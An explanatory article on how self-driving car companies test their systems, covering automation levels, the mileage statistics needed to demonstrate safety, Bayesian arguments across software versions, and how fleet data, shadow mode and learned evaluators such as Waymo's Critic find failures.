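# Testing self-driving cars: continual testing, human supervision and the evidence that they work

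## What self-driving companies test, and why they keep testing after launch

A self-driving car's automated driving system (ADS) consists of the sensors, computers and software that do all the driving, from detecting other road users to steering and braking. It does this within conditions the developer states in advance. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. Several companies in the United States and China now run similar services.

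Like carmakers, companies that run driverless cars test them before launch, and they keep testing for as long as the cars are on the road. This is because they keep changing the software and using it in new places, and the cars keep meeting situations in traffic that engineers hadn't anticipated.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, divides driving automation into six levels based on how a person and the system share the driving. A higher level does not mean that a car drives better.

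| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|--|--|--|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task in stated conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
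| 4 | Performs the whole driving task in stated conditions, and brings the car to a safe state without help if something fails | Need not be in the car |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a human could drive | Need not be in the car |

Level 2 and Level 4 cars can look alike to a passenger, since both may hold their lane and distance on a motorway for an hour, but they differ in who has to notice when something goes wrong. A Level 2 system that does not react to a stopped lorry may still be working as its maker described, because the driver is expected to brake. A Level 4 system has no such driver to rely on, so it must either deal with the lorry or stop somewhere safe. The company therefore needs evidence about the system alone at Level 4, whereas at Level 2 it has to test the driver and the system together, including whether people really do keep watching the road.

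Level 4 applies only inside the operational design domain, or ODD, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer built the system for. Calling a car driverless therefore means little unless the company states the domain, and companies change their domains often. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that Waymo added that area in one week of October 2026, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. Companies also shrink their domains. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo took its cars off freeways in the spring of 2026 and gradually brought them back at the end of July, more than two months later. Excluding a type of road removes a risk immediately, while engineers are still working on the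 software.

Companies need to test again when they expand to a new area, because a good record in Phoenix is only limited evidence of how their cars will handle snow, trams or German road signs. For its planned launch in Germany, Waymo intended to start by mapping streets and running tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

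### Why nobody can read a neural network's behaviour off its specification

Programmers write some of a self-driving car's software as rules, such as one that makes the car stop at the line when the light is red. A tester can read the rule, work out what the car should do and check that the car does it.

Other parts of the system are learned components, which engineers train on examples. To build a pedestrian detector, they collect many images in which people have marked the pedestrians. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the marks. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for military testers, says computer-vision models can have up to hundreds of millions of these numbers, called parameters. Individual parameters generally have no straightforward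 meaning. A specification can require the detector to find pedestrians in rain at a given distance, but a tester can't use it to predict how the network will respond to a pedestrian carrying a mattress, because that depends on the training examples and what the network learned from them.

Testing a learned component only from the outside, however thoroughly, can miss failures. Ordinary machinery mostly behaves smoothly, so if the brakes perform well at 30 and at 50 miles an hour, an engineer can safely assume that they perform well at 40. Statistical test plans depend on such assumptions about untested points, and the Department of Defense warns its testers that learned components often do not allow them. A very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output, and the inputs that cause failures may be scattered among those that don't, well inside the range that the tests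 seemed to cover.

Physical machines also behave irregularly under some conditions, but testers usually know where to look. For example, physics predicts that an aircraft will behave differently near the speed of sound. For most learned components, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. The department therefore advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, by different methods, because a good average can hide a severe failure.

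### Acceptance testing in the Air Force, continual testing in the car industry

The US Air Force asked a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, how it should test AI. The committee's report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), uses autonomous vehicles as its case study. These vehicles use AI where lives are at stake, and their engineering resembles some of what the Air Force wants from its own autonomy programmes.

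The Air Force traditionally tests aircraft and weapons in stages that lead to a final acceptance. Developmental testers first check a system against its technical specification and contract. Operational testers then try it with representative crews, in conditions as close to combat as they can arrange. A system that fails goes back a stage, and one that passes goes to the units that will use it. The Air Force eventually declares the system fully operational, often years later, which completes both development and testing. The committee credited this sequence with working well for most weapon systems for seventy years, but concluded that it fails for AI.

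The committee treated it as certain that, after delivery, an AI model will meet conditions that its training data did not contain and behave in ways nobody anticipated. Someone then has to notice the problem, retrieve the sensor data from that moment, retrain the model, and test the new version on both the old and the new conditions. To show that the Air Force's process does not provide for this work, the committee took an imaginary AI system through it, generously assuming that the data, requirements and test equipment were all in order. The system still went to a unit that had no way to monitor, retrain or recertify it, and no staff trained to do so.

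The National Academies committee pointed out that most current models do not learn in the field. Engineers train, test and install them, and a given input then produces a predictable output. But the input varies because of sensor noise, faulty equipment and weather. The software itself changes when engineers retrain it, and they then have to look for regressions, which are things the new version does worse than the old one.

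The committee relied heavily on NVIDIA, which supplies chips and software for automated driving, to learn how car companies handle this. NVIDIA's safety team assumes that an AI component will always have some way of failing and that no known formal method can prove it correct. To limit the danger, the team pairs neural networks with rule-based software for redundancy and tests continually. It writes a specification, identifies the risks, and breaks the resulting requirements into pieces small enough to test. It then uses results from simulation and from test cars on the road to update the specification. The team treats building a neural network as a manufacturing process and inspects the tools as well as the product, because a bug in a tool can cause a fault in the network.

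Compared with self-driving companies, the Air Force lacked much of what it would need after the first delivery. The companies had invested early in central data stores from which engineers could easily assemble training sets. The Air Force had worked on access to its data but had no rigorous tools for creating, tracking and improving training sets. The companies also ran simulations on a large scale and had a fleet of cars that kept sending back new data. The Air Force had no equivalent of the fleet, and its simulation was ad hoc and would not scale.

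The evidence for this comparison is weaker on the commercial side than on the military side. Company briefings are better evidence that a method exists than that it works, and NVIDIA supplies the industry but does not operate taxis. The committee described commercial AI testing as a field still under development. The military is also not to blame for part of the gap, because commercial tools tend to assume a constant, fast connection to the cloud, which an air base near the fighting may not have.

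The Pentagon has since moved towards the companies' approach, at least in its guidance. Its February 2025 guidebook on AI treats testing as something that continues throughout a system's life. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published that September, recommends monitoring systems in use in real time and making structured arguments from evidence, which driving companies call safety cases. The department concedes in the same guidebook that current policy does not always support continuous testing.

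### Once around the loop

Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard for a cloud of steam above a manhole, and the car behind only just stops in time. The taxi's log records the braking, and engineers pick out the event and search the fleet's records for similar ones. They cannot keep all the sensor data. The National Academies committee reported that some developers selectively save data from moments when the software and a human driver disagreed, which leaves them less to sort through.

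Trained labellers then mark the steam in the recordings, and engineers may add artificial examples with different lighting and angles before they train a new version of the network. They test the new version on the original recording, a method known as log replay. The car behind does exactly what it did on the day, whatever the new software does, so engineers also use closed-loop simulation, in which the other vehicles respond. They also run the new version through situations that the old one handled well, because a network that now passes through steam without braking might do the same with smoke or a pedestrian in a pale coat.

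If the results hold up, the company tests the new version on a track and then on public roads. Reviewers examine the evidence and decide whether the risk that remains after all the known fixes is low enough for release. Larger changes require more evidence. The committee expected later versions of a model to need shorter testing than early ones in most cases, in proportion to the scope of each update. A cautious company then installs the software on part of the fleet first, so that any remaining fault reaches few cars, and monitors it before extending the release. Engineers find new failures through this monitoring and repeat the process.

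Testing involves three groups of people with different jobs. Test drivers sit in the car during road tests, supervise the system and take over when necessary. Remote assistants work elsewhere and answer requests from vehicles that cannot resolve a situation, or suggest a path, while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In California, Waymo's assistants helped its cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, which Hubbard calculates as 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. Reviewers have no contact with the cars, but their decision about the software affects every vehicle that receives it.

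Engineers use the term "human-AI teaming" for the division of work between people and the system, and for the design and testing of that division. Teaming has to be measured separately because a good system and a competent person can still work poorly together. The National Academies committee wanted developers to define these measures during design and keep applying them once a system is in use. It found that the Air Force had no standard process for doing either.

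### Driverless services at the end of 2026

Waymo is the clear leader in the United States. By October it was operating about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026). Three of its cities, Denver, San Diego and Tampa, had opened only in September, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) describes the company letting riders in gradually from a list of tens of thousands. Its cars have now driven more than 300 million autonomous miles, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026).

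Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, runs a service called Apollo Go. By October it was operating or testing in 30 cities, including some where it was only testing, such as London. It carries passengers in driverless cars in Shenzhen, Dubai and other places. According to Baidu's figures, summarised in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), its cars drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) autonomously in the third quarter and more than 390 million kilometres in all. These totals may include driving with a safety operator on board, so they are not directly comparable with counts of miles driven with only passengers or nobody in the car. Zoox, Pony.ai and WeRide had also begun carrying passengers in driverless cars by 2025.

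The most detailed public figures come from California, where companies must report to the state's utilities regulator. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard's report on the regulator's data. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state between July and September, nearly half of them with no rider aboard. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million miles would occur about every three days in California alone. Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. A fleet that size would encounter rare situations far more often, and a faulty software release would reach far more streets.

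## How many miles of driving would prove safety

The most direct way to show that a driverless car is safe would be to drive it a long way and count the crashes. This is hard because the standard is human driving, which causes very few deaths per mile. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet could cover tens of millions of miles without a death and still be more dangerous than ordinary traffic.

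### The distance needed without a death

If a car has the same small chance, r, of causing a death in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is very small. This chance shrinks as n grows, so after enough miles without a death, the company can reject the idea that the death rate is as high as r, because such a record would be too unlikely at that rate.

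The confidence level, C, sets how unlikely is unlikely enough. At 95% confidence, a car with a death rate of r must have no more than a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the distance:

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(1 − C) is almost exactly 3, so the required distance is 3 divided by the rate. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 275 million miles. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a second raises it to about 578 million.

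The 95% confidence level means that a car at least as deadly as the average human driver would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a passing car is safe. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would still have about a 45% chance of failing the test because of a death within 275 million miles.

### The RAND calculation of 2016

Kalra and Paddock made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for RAND, an American research organisation. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

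That distance would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody died. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was better, allowing for some deaths. If h is the human death rate and a is the car's, the distance is:

n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − a))²

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of declaring the cars better when they are not, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of recognising cars that really are better. If the cars' death rate is 20% below the human one, the test would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Over that distance the cars would cause about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124. A count of that size varies by about ten either way by chance, so a smaller sample could easily hide the difference. A company that accepted a 50% chance of recognising the improvement would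 need 5 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% better, an 80% chance would require 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before launch. But Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that a fleet of 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks, and called widespread deployment the true test. Waymo's cars have since passed 275 million miles, most of them after the company opened its service to the public. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale deployment can remove the uncertainty about safety, but that uncertainty is too great to justify deployment with high confidence.

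The required mileage also changes with the death rate, which the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes each year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes the requirement 272 million miles, almost the same as in 2016. The rate had risen to 1.38 in 2021, when 217 million miles would have been enough. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require 294 million miles, although the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second. The National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit organisation that makes its own estimates, puts the rate for the same six months at 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly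 in First Half of 2026*.

Differences between places matter more. In 2025 Massachusetts had 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles and Arizona had 1.50, according to NHTSA. A company would need 526 million miles without a death to show that its cars match drivers in Massachusetts, and 200 million to show that they match those in Arizona.

### Counting injuries and crashes instead

Injuries and minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure them much sooner. Kalra and Paddock applied the same methods to all three, at 95% confidence:

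| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show the cars are no worse | Miles to show the cars are 20% better |
|--|--|--|--|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column is more realistic for crashes, since no fleet avoids them all. Google's cars had 11 in their first 1.3 million miles, though seven were too minor for an official report. Airbag deployments are a useful measure of crashes that are worse than a scrape but not necessarily fatal, partly because the car can record them automatically. If human drivers set off an airbag once in a million miles, for example, a fleet would need to drive 3 million miles without setting one off.

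When the RAND figures came out, the safety engineer Peter Bishop proposed using crashes instead of deaths to measure safety. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) argued that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal and would still be there in a driverless car. He read off the RAND graph that about a million miles would be enough to show a crash rate at least as good as a human driver's. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year by driving 10,000 miles each.

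Bishop's argument works only if a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. At the 2013 rates, there was one death for every 174 reported crashes. A fleet that had half as many crashes, but one death for every 80 of them, would kill slightly more people than human drivers do. This could happen if the software avoided most minor collisions in slow traffic but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian when driving fast. Driverless crashes could also be less deadly, because alcohol plays a part in about 41% of fatal crashes and doesn't impair software.

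Driverless taxis cover many of their miles empty, so a low injury rate may partly reflect how few people were in the cars. Before using injuries or crashes as a proxy for deaths, a company needs separate evidence about how severe its crashes are, such as the speed of impact and who was hit.

Some developers also point to disengagements, when a test driver takes over from the system. These are even more common and less closely connected with deaths. Zhao, Salako and colleagues accept in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that a company can use the trend in disengagements to plan its testing, but they argue against basing safety claims on it.

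### Why the miles lose value when the car changes

The calculations above are valid only if the death rate stays constant. That is reasonable for a finished car in unchanging conditions, but developers keep retraining the software. Each new version has its own unknown death rate, and strictly speaking its count of miles starts again at zero. Moving to a snowier city or to a new vehicle with different sensors has the same effect. With neural networks, engineers can't assume that a small change to the software causes only a small change in risk.

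At its recent pace, Waymo's large fleet in California would drive about 11 million miles with a version that stayed in use for one month. That is enough to test whether the version's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers, but only about 4% of the distance needed to run the same test for deaths.

Discarding all the miles driven by earlier versions is too strict, though, because a new version usually has much in common with the last one. Statisticians have tried to work out how much of the old record a company may still count, and how much it may add from evidence it had before its cars reached the road.

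### Bayesian priors and pooling across versions

A company knows something about its car before road testing starts, from simulation and from checks on its emergency systems. Bayesian statistics includes this knowledge as a prior, a probability that the assessor assigns before the test and updates as test miles accumulate. A prior chosen for convenience may contain assumptions that nobody can defend, so Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a target death rate and how confident they are that the car meets it, and the method fills in the rest of the prior in the least favourable way.

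Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, or gives odds of 9 to 1, that a car has met its target of being a hundred times safer than a human driver. In the least favourable case, the other 10% is the probability that the car is slightly worse than a human driver, because that kind of unsafe car is the hardest to detect. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. The test driving therefore has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and must multiply them by 171. That takes 476 million miles without a death, more than the 275 million in the RAND calculation.

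Most of the reduction in required miles therefore comes from the prior, and 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a strong assumption. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could rest on a simple safety system that stops the car without using machine learning, since engineers can verify such a system by established methods. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, are less hopeful, because some hazards are hard for a safety monitor to detect and nobody can establish how well a monitor works without testing it with the car it is meant to protect.

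Safety calculations also depend on detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log records failures but not their type, an assessor who tries to be conservative may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. To fill in the missing detail, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary.

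The same Bayesian approach applies to software updates. Zhao and colleagues suppose that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and ask how far the new one must drive to support the same claim. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million. That last figure is more than the old version needed, because the old miles don't reduce the 20% chance that the update made the car worse. The same figures apply to a move from one city to another.

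*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extended this work on using miles driven before a change as evidence of safety. Pooling miles across versions is sound to the extent that the company can show each update left the car no more dangerous. It has to show this mainly by testing for regressions, since the old driving record contains no information about the new software.

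### Growing the fleet slowly

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate how long a fleet can probably keep operating without an accident, given how long it has already done so. They call this period the confidence horizon, and it is easier to establish than the death rate. If an assessor starts out 92% confident that the software has no dangerous faults, a record without accidents justifies 95% confidence that the fleet will drive about five times as far again without one. For a fleet of constant size, two months without an accident would justify the same confidence that the next ten will be accident-free.

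The horizon is shorter for a growing fleet. If new cars arrive at a steady rate, the total distance driven rises with the square of time, and a year without accidents supports only about 1.45 more years of driving, instead of five for a fleet of constant size. In one example, five vehicles run for two years before a factory starts adding ten a month, and the horizon drops to 10 months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. A company can use such figures to decide how quickly to expand.

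The starting assumption suits a factory crane better than a city taxi, because nobody could be 92% confident that the taxi's software was free of dangerous faults. For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues offer an approximation that covers only about the first million kilometres of testing. The talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) argues that expanding deployment based on accident-free miles exposes the public to undue risk, as does releasing updates in phases on the same reasoning. It proposes basing expansion on the safety case instead. The arithmetic supports the talk's objection where deaths are concerned, because a car ten times as deadly as a human driver would have about a 90% chance of completing its first million miles without killing anyone.

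### What driving alone can settle

The aviation industry had the same difficulty in the 1990s. Its rules allowed at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and researchers argued that nobody could fly enough test hours to demonstrate this. Western regulators chose to check that developers followed good practice rather than require statistical proof for software, as Bishop and colleagues recount. Car companies can't simply copy this solution, because established ways of verifying ordinary software do not work for neural networks.

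Developers turned to simulation because they can run a new version of their software through thousands of dangerous situations before it drives on a street. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) call simulation the only workable way to test conditions too rare or dangerous to reproduce on real roads. The results are only as good as the simulator, so companies also release software in stages while they accumulate real miles.

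A company with several thousand cars can still measure their rate of common crashes and injuries within months, and the cars will meet situations that nobody thought to simulate. Showing that a car is dangerous can also take far fewer miles than showing that it is safe. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of three or more separate fatal crashes in 10 million miles, so that many crashes would be strong evidence that the cars were worse than human drivers.

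## Finding failures in the driving of the fleet

A driverless taxi's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) mostly record ordinary driving that the software already handles well, and the company can keep only a small part of the data. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Big Data to Fast Data* that the car should choose what to keep as it drives, because uploading everything first is slow and expensive.

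Engineers find failures in the fleet's driving with triggers, which are conditions that make the car save a clip of the seconds around an event and upload it. They use these clips for retraining and add the event to a permanent set of tests for later versions.

### What makes a car save a clip

The simplest triggers are thresholds on signals the car already measures, such as hard braking or an impact. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, its driverless taxis save clips of up to 30 seconds after a collision, an airbag deployment or a rider's use of the emergency stop. Engineers can define a near miss by the time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If the gap is 10 metres and closing at 5 metres a second, the vehicles will collide in two seconds unless one brakes or swerves.

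Fixed rules produce many false alarms. In *DriveJudge*, an NVIDIA study, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched recordings of human driving for clips that scored badly on a standard set of driving rules, then asked people whether the driving was reasonable. The reviewers objected to only 15.3% of the two-second samples. For example, a driver who crosses a lane line to get round an obstacle breaks a rule but drives sensibly. Braking triggers also miss cases where the car should have braked but did not, unless it hits something with enough force to set them off.

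A takeover by a human can reveal some of those cases, because the person may have seen what the software did not. Tesla's 2017 software logged every time a driver overrode its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, with the steering wheel, brake or stalk, according to Teslarati, a news site that covers the company. Two former employees told Reuters (2026) that they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second when the software failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. But drivers also take over because they are impatient or want a different route. And once a company removes the test driver, it no longer has these takeovers to record.

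In shadow mode, driving software runs on a vehicle without controlling it, and the company compares the software's choices with the driver's. If the driver brakes when the software would not have, the car can save a clip. This works even if the owner never uses automated driving. A disagreement is only a reason to investigate, since the driver may have made the mistake.

Riders, residents and other road users report failures too. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, lists feedback from riders and communities among its ways of finding problems. Four former Tesla employees told Reuters that managers often started projects after seeing mistakes in news reports or on social media. One project began with a video in which light reflected off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut the system down. Another followed reports of cars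 failing to stop at railway crossings. Either Tesla's own triggers had missed these problems or nobody had given them priority.

Companies also use neural networks trained to judge driving from recordings. Unlike a braking threshold, these learned evaluators can take the situation into account, and they can review far more driving than people could watch.

Some of this selection happens outside the car. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public collection of unusual driving situations, Waymo's researchers used rules and AI models that interpret images and text to search logs covering millions of miles. They sorted the results into categories such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and debris, which included animals and furniture.

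The value of a clip depends on which clips the company already has, because the hundredth recording of the same roadworks adds little. Reis and colleagues point out that most triggers don't account for this. Even in a network trained to detect unusual scenes, what counts as normal is fixed until engineers retrain it. The researchers propose comparing each moment of driving with a running summary of the clips already collected, but they have not yet validated the full approach in real driving.

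### From a missed surfboard to a permanent test

When Motional, a developer of driverless taxis, expanded to Santa Monica, its cars began to meet pedestrians carrying surfboards, who were absent from its recordings of other cities. Suppose one of them steps into a crossing as a car approaches at 25 miles an hour. The software mistakes the board for part of a parked van and recognises the person only 13 metres away, a little over a second before the car would reach them. The car brakes hard and stops just in time, and the hard-braking trigger saves the clip.

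An engineer sorting the clip first has to work out which part of the system failed. Here the planning software braked as soon as it received the detection of the pedestrian, so the fault lies in perception.

The clip then needs correct labels, which people can draw by hand, but slowly. Motional's public dataset nuScenes contains only five hours of driving, in which people marked 1.4 million objects, and the company argues in its account of automatic labelling that hand labelling is too expensive to cover every road. An automatic labeller is a neural network that runs in a data centre, where it has more time and computing power than the software in the car. It can also use later frames to interpret earlier ones. Once the pedestrian has turned and is clearly visible, the labeller can trace them back to the moment they first appeared, 33 metres from the car. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head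 of AI, described this benefit of hindsight in a talk covered by TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), and added that people could clean up and verify the results.

Motional also compares the automatic labels with what the car detected at the time, and lets engineers search the objects it missed. They can find other pedestrians with surfboards, including some who were never in the car's path and for whom nobody braked.

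The engineers use some of these clips for training and keep others, including the original, for testing. A network tested on a clip it was trained on might pass only because it had memorised the scene. The engineers also need a pass mark, which might be detecting the pedestrian from at least 30 metres away, because gentle braking from 25 miles an hour takes about 21. The recording is enough to test perception, but to test how the whole car behaves, they have to simulate the scene or stage it on a track. Teslarati reported on a series of Tesla's track tests, with 16 videos, and Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, said that real events from customers' cars had inspired the tests.

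The clip stays in the regression test set after the network passes, because a later round of training could bring the failure back.

### Tesla's customer cars

Most of Tesla's data comes from cars that customers own and drive, with or without Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. In May 2016 its Autopilot director said that the fleet supplied data from a million miles of driving roughly every ten hours. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Director Makes Several Interesting Comments* (2016) reported that engineers could also test new software on customers' cars without the owners knowing. The following year, according to CleanTechnica's *New Tesla Autopilot Software Update Increases Shadow Mode Data Collection* (2017), Tesla said it had begun collecting short video clips from the cars' cameras.

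Tesla told California's vehicle regulator that in shadow mode, features ran in the background without operating the controls, and that it compared them with its existing Autopilot and with how people drove. Automotive Testing Technology International quoted the letter in February 2018. Tesla tested no cars in autonomous mode on the state's public roads in 2017, and for 2019 it reported 12.2 autonomous miles there, all from one demonstration run. In its letter for 2019, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla reports fully autonomous miles for first time in years*, Tesla said that virtually all customers had consented to shadow mode and that it could collect data from particular roads and situations.

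By 2021 the company was using more than 200 triggers to find errors in object detection. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, its dataset had been through the shadow-mode loop seven times and contained a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects. NVIDIA wrote that Tesla ran the network through these clips until it made no mistakes, then returned it to the cars. A perfect score on familiar clips shows little about how the network will perform on new roads, so the next round of shadow mode was the useful test.

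Tesla cites billions of miles driven, but it keeps video of only a small part of them. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* describes clips of several megabytes, collected only in limited scenarios, and warns that the data may not capture an entire event. Owners must now opt in to what Tesla calls fleet learning. Tesla also gathers road data with its own marked cars, according to its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023).

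People still do much of the sorting. Reuters interviewed nine former labellers and a former self-driving engineer, who described hundreds of workers in Utah annotating good and bad driving and passing problems on to engineers. A separate team in Palo Alto, nicknamed the "trauma team", reviewed near misses with pedestrians. Five of the former labellers said that clips regularly showed speeding and that engineers and managers treated it as a low priority.

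### Waymo's Critic and its two learning loops

Waymo says it has automated more of the judging. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, which Waymo published in December 2025, describes three AI systems. The Driver plans the car's movements, the Simulator creates traffic for it to practise in, and the Critic judges how well it drove. Waymo makes all three by adapting one large neural network called the Foundation Model. The adapted versions, called teachers, are too big to run in a car or to process hundreds of millions of miles, so engineers train smaller student models to reproduce what the teachers do.

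The student Critics search driving logs for interesting or problematic events and comment on the driving quality. The teacher Critics produce training material for the students and build evaluation datasets, which automates part of the work in the surfboard example.

Waymo's inner learning loop runs entirely in simulation. The Driver learns there through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which it receives rewards or penalties for its actions. The outer loop starts on the road, where the Critic flags poor driving by cars with no human driver. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did and trains the Driver on them. It then tests the new version in the Simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem is fixed. The company releases the software only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

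According to the August 2026 account, the Critic checks millions of miles of road driving a week and tens of billions in simulation for anything from a breach of traffic law to uncomfortable braking. Engineers concentrate on the most complex cases. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers but now has far more autonomous miles than manual ones. This makes the Critic more important, because on most of those miles there is no human driver's choice to compare with the car's.

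### Failures that the triggers miss

Suppose a car passes a cyclist far too closely because its software misjudged the distance. Nobody brakes, the cyclist does not complain, and the log records ordinary overtaking. Engineers will not learn of the mistake unless an evaluator recognises it.

Using a second neural network to evaluate the driving software helps only if it makes different mistakes. If the software and the evaluator each miss one dangerous event in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. If the same gap in their training causes both to fail, both could miss close to one in a thousand. The National Academies committee reported that no known technique could analyse such shared failures in deep neural networks, so engineers cannot simply multiply the two rates.

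The Critic and the Driver come from the same Foundation Model, so they may share blind spots. Waymo says that a separate and demanding Critic keeps the Driver from "grading its own homework". This is partly convincing, because the Critic has a different task and can review a drive afterwards. But if the Foundation Model barely distinguishes some unusual object from its background, both systems may inherit that weakness, and neither of Waymo's accounts explains how the company looks for errors that the two systems share.

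Besides public feedback, Waymo uses several methods of evaluation and expert human judgement before a release. A separate validation layer in the car tests each planned path against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo said that relying on a single end-to-end system, in which one network does everything from sensing to steering, was risky because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but according to the December account, the Foundation Model's own list of objects and road features makes this validation possible. If the model leaves a pedestrian off that list, the validation layer might therefore miss the pedestrian too.

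Shadow mode also cannot show what would have happened if the software had been driving. If the software would have changed lanes but the driver stayed in lane, the recording cannot show whether the car behind would have made room. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes that real driving records only one outcome for each episode. Its researchers had to use a simulator to rerun the same scene with a different action, and even then the other vehicle followed a fixed script. The real car also stays on the driver's path after the first disagreement, so the software never has to recover from its own mistake. Shadow mode is therefore better for testing perception than decisions, because a recording can often settle whether a pedestrian was there.

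Waymo makes a related argument for its driverless miles. It says that people supervising a car resolve difficult situations without noticing, so the system never has to handle them. The argument also serves Waymo's interests, because it already has a large driverless fleet.

### Evidence that the method works

Independent researchers have measured learned evaluators, though not the ones that companies use on their fleets. *DriveCritic* (2025) trained a model to choose the better of two possible paths in difficult situations, and it agreed with human experts 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Sun and colleagues set a harder task, which was to separate reasonable driving from failures in 1,083 clips that people had already judged. They measured how often an evaluator gave a randomly chosen reasonable clip a higher score than a randomly chosen failure:

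| Evaluator | Reasonable clip scored higher |
|--|--|
| Guessing | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1, a general model from Google | 57% |
| Standard driving rules | 58% |
| DriveJudge | 79% |

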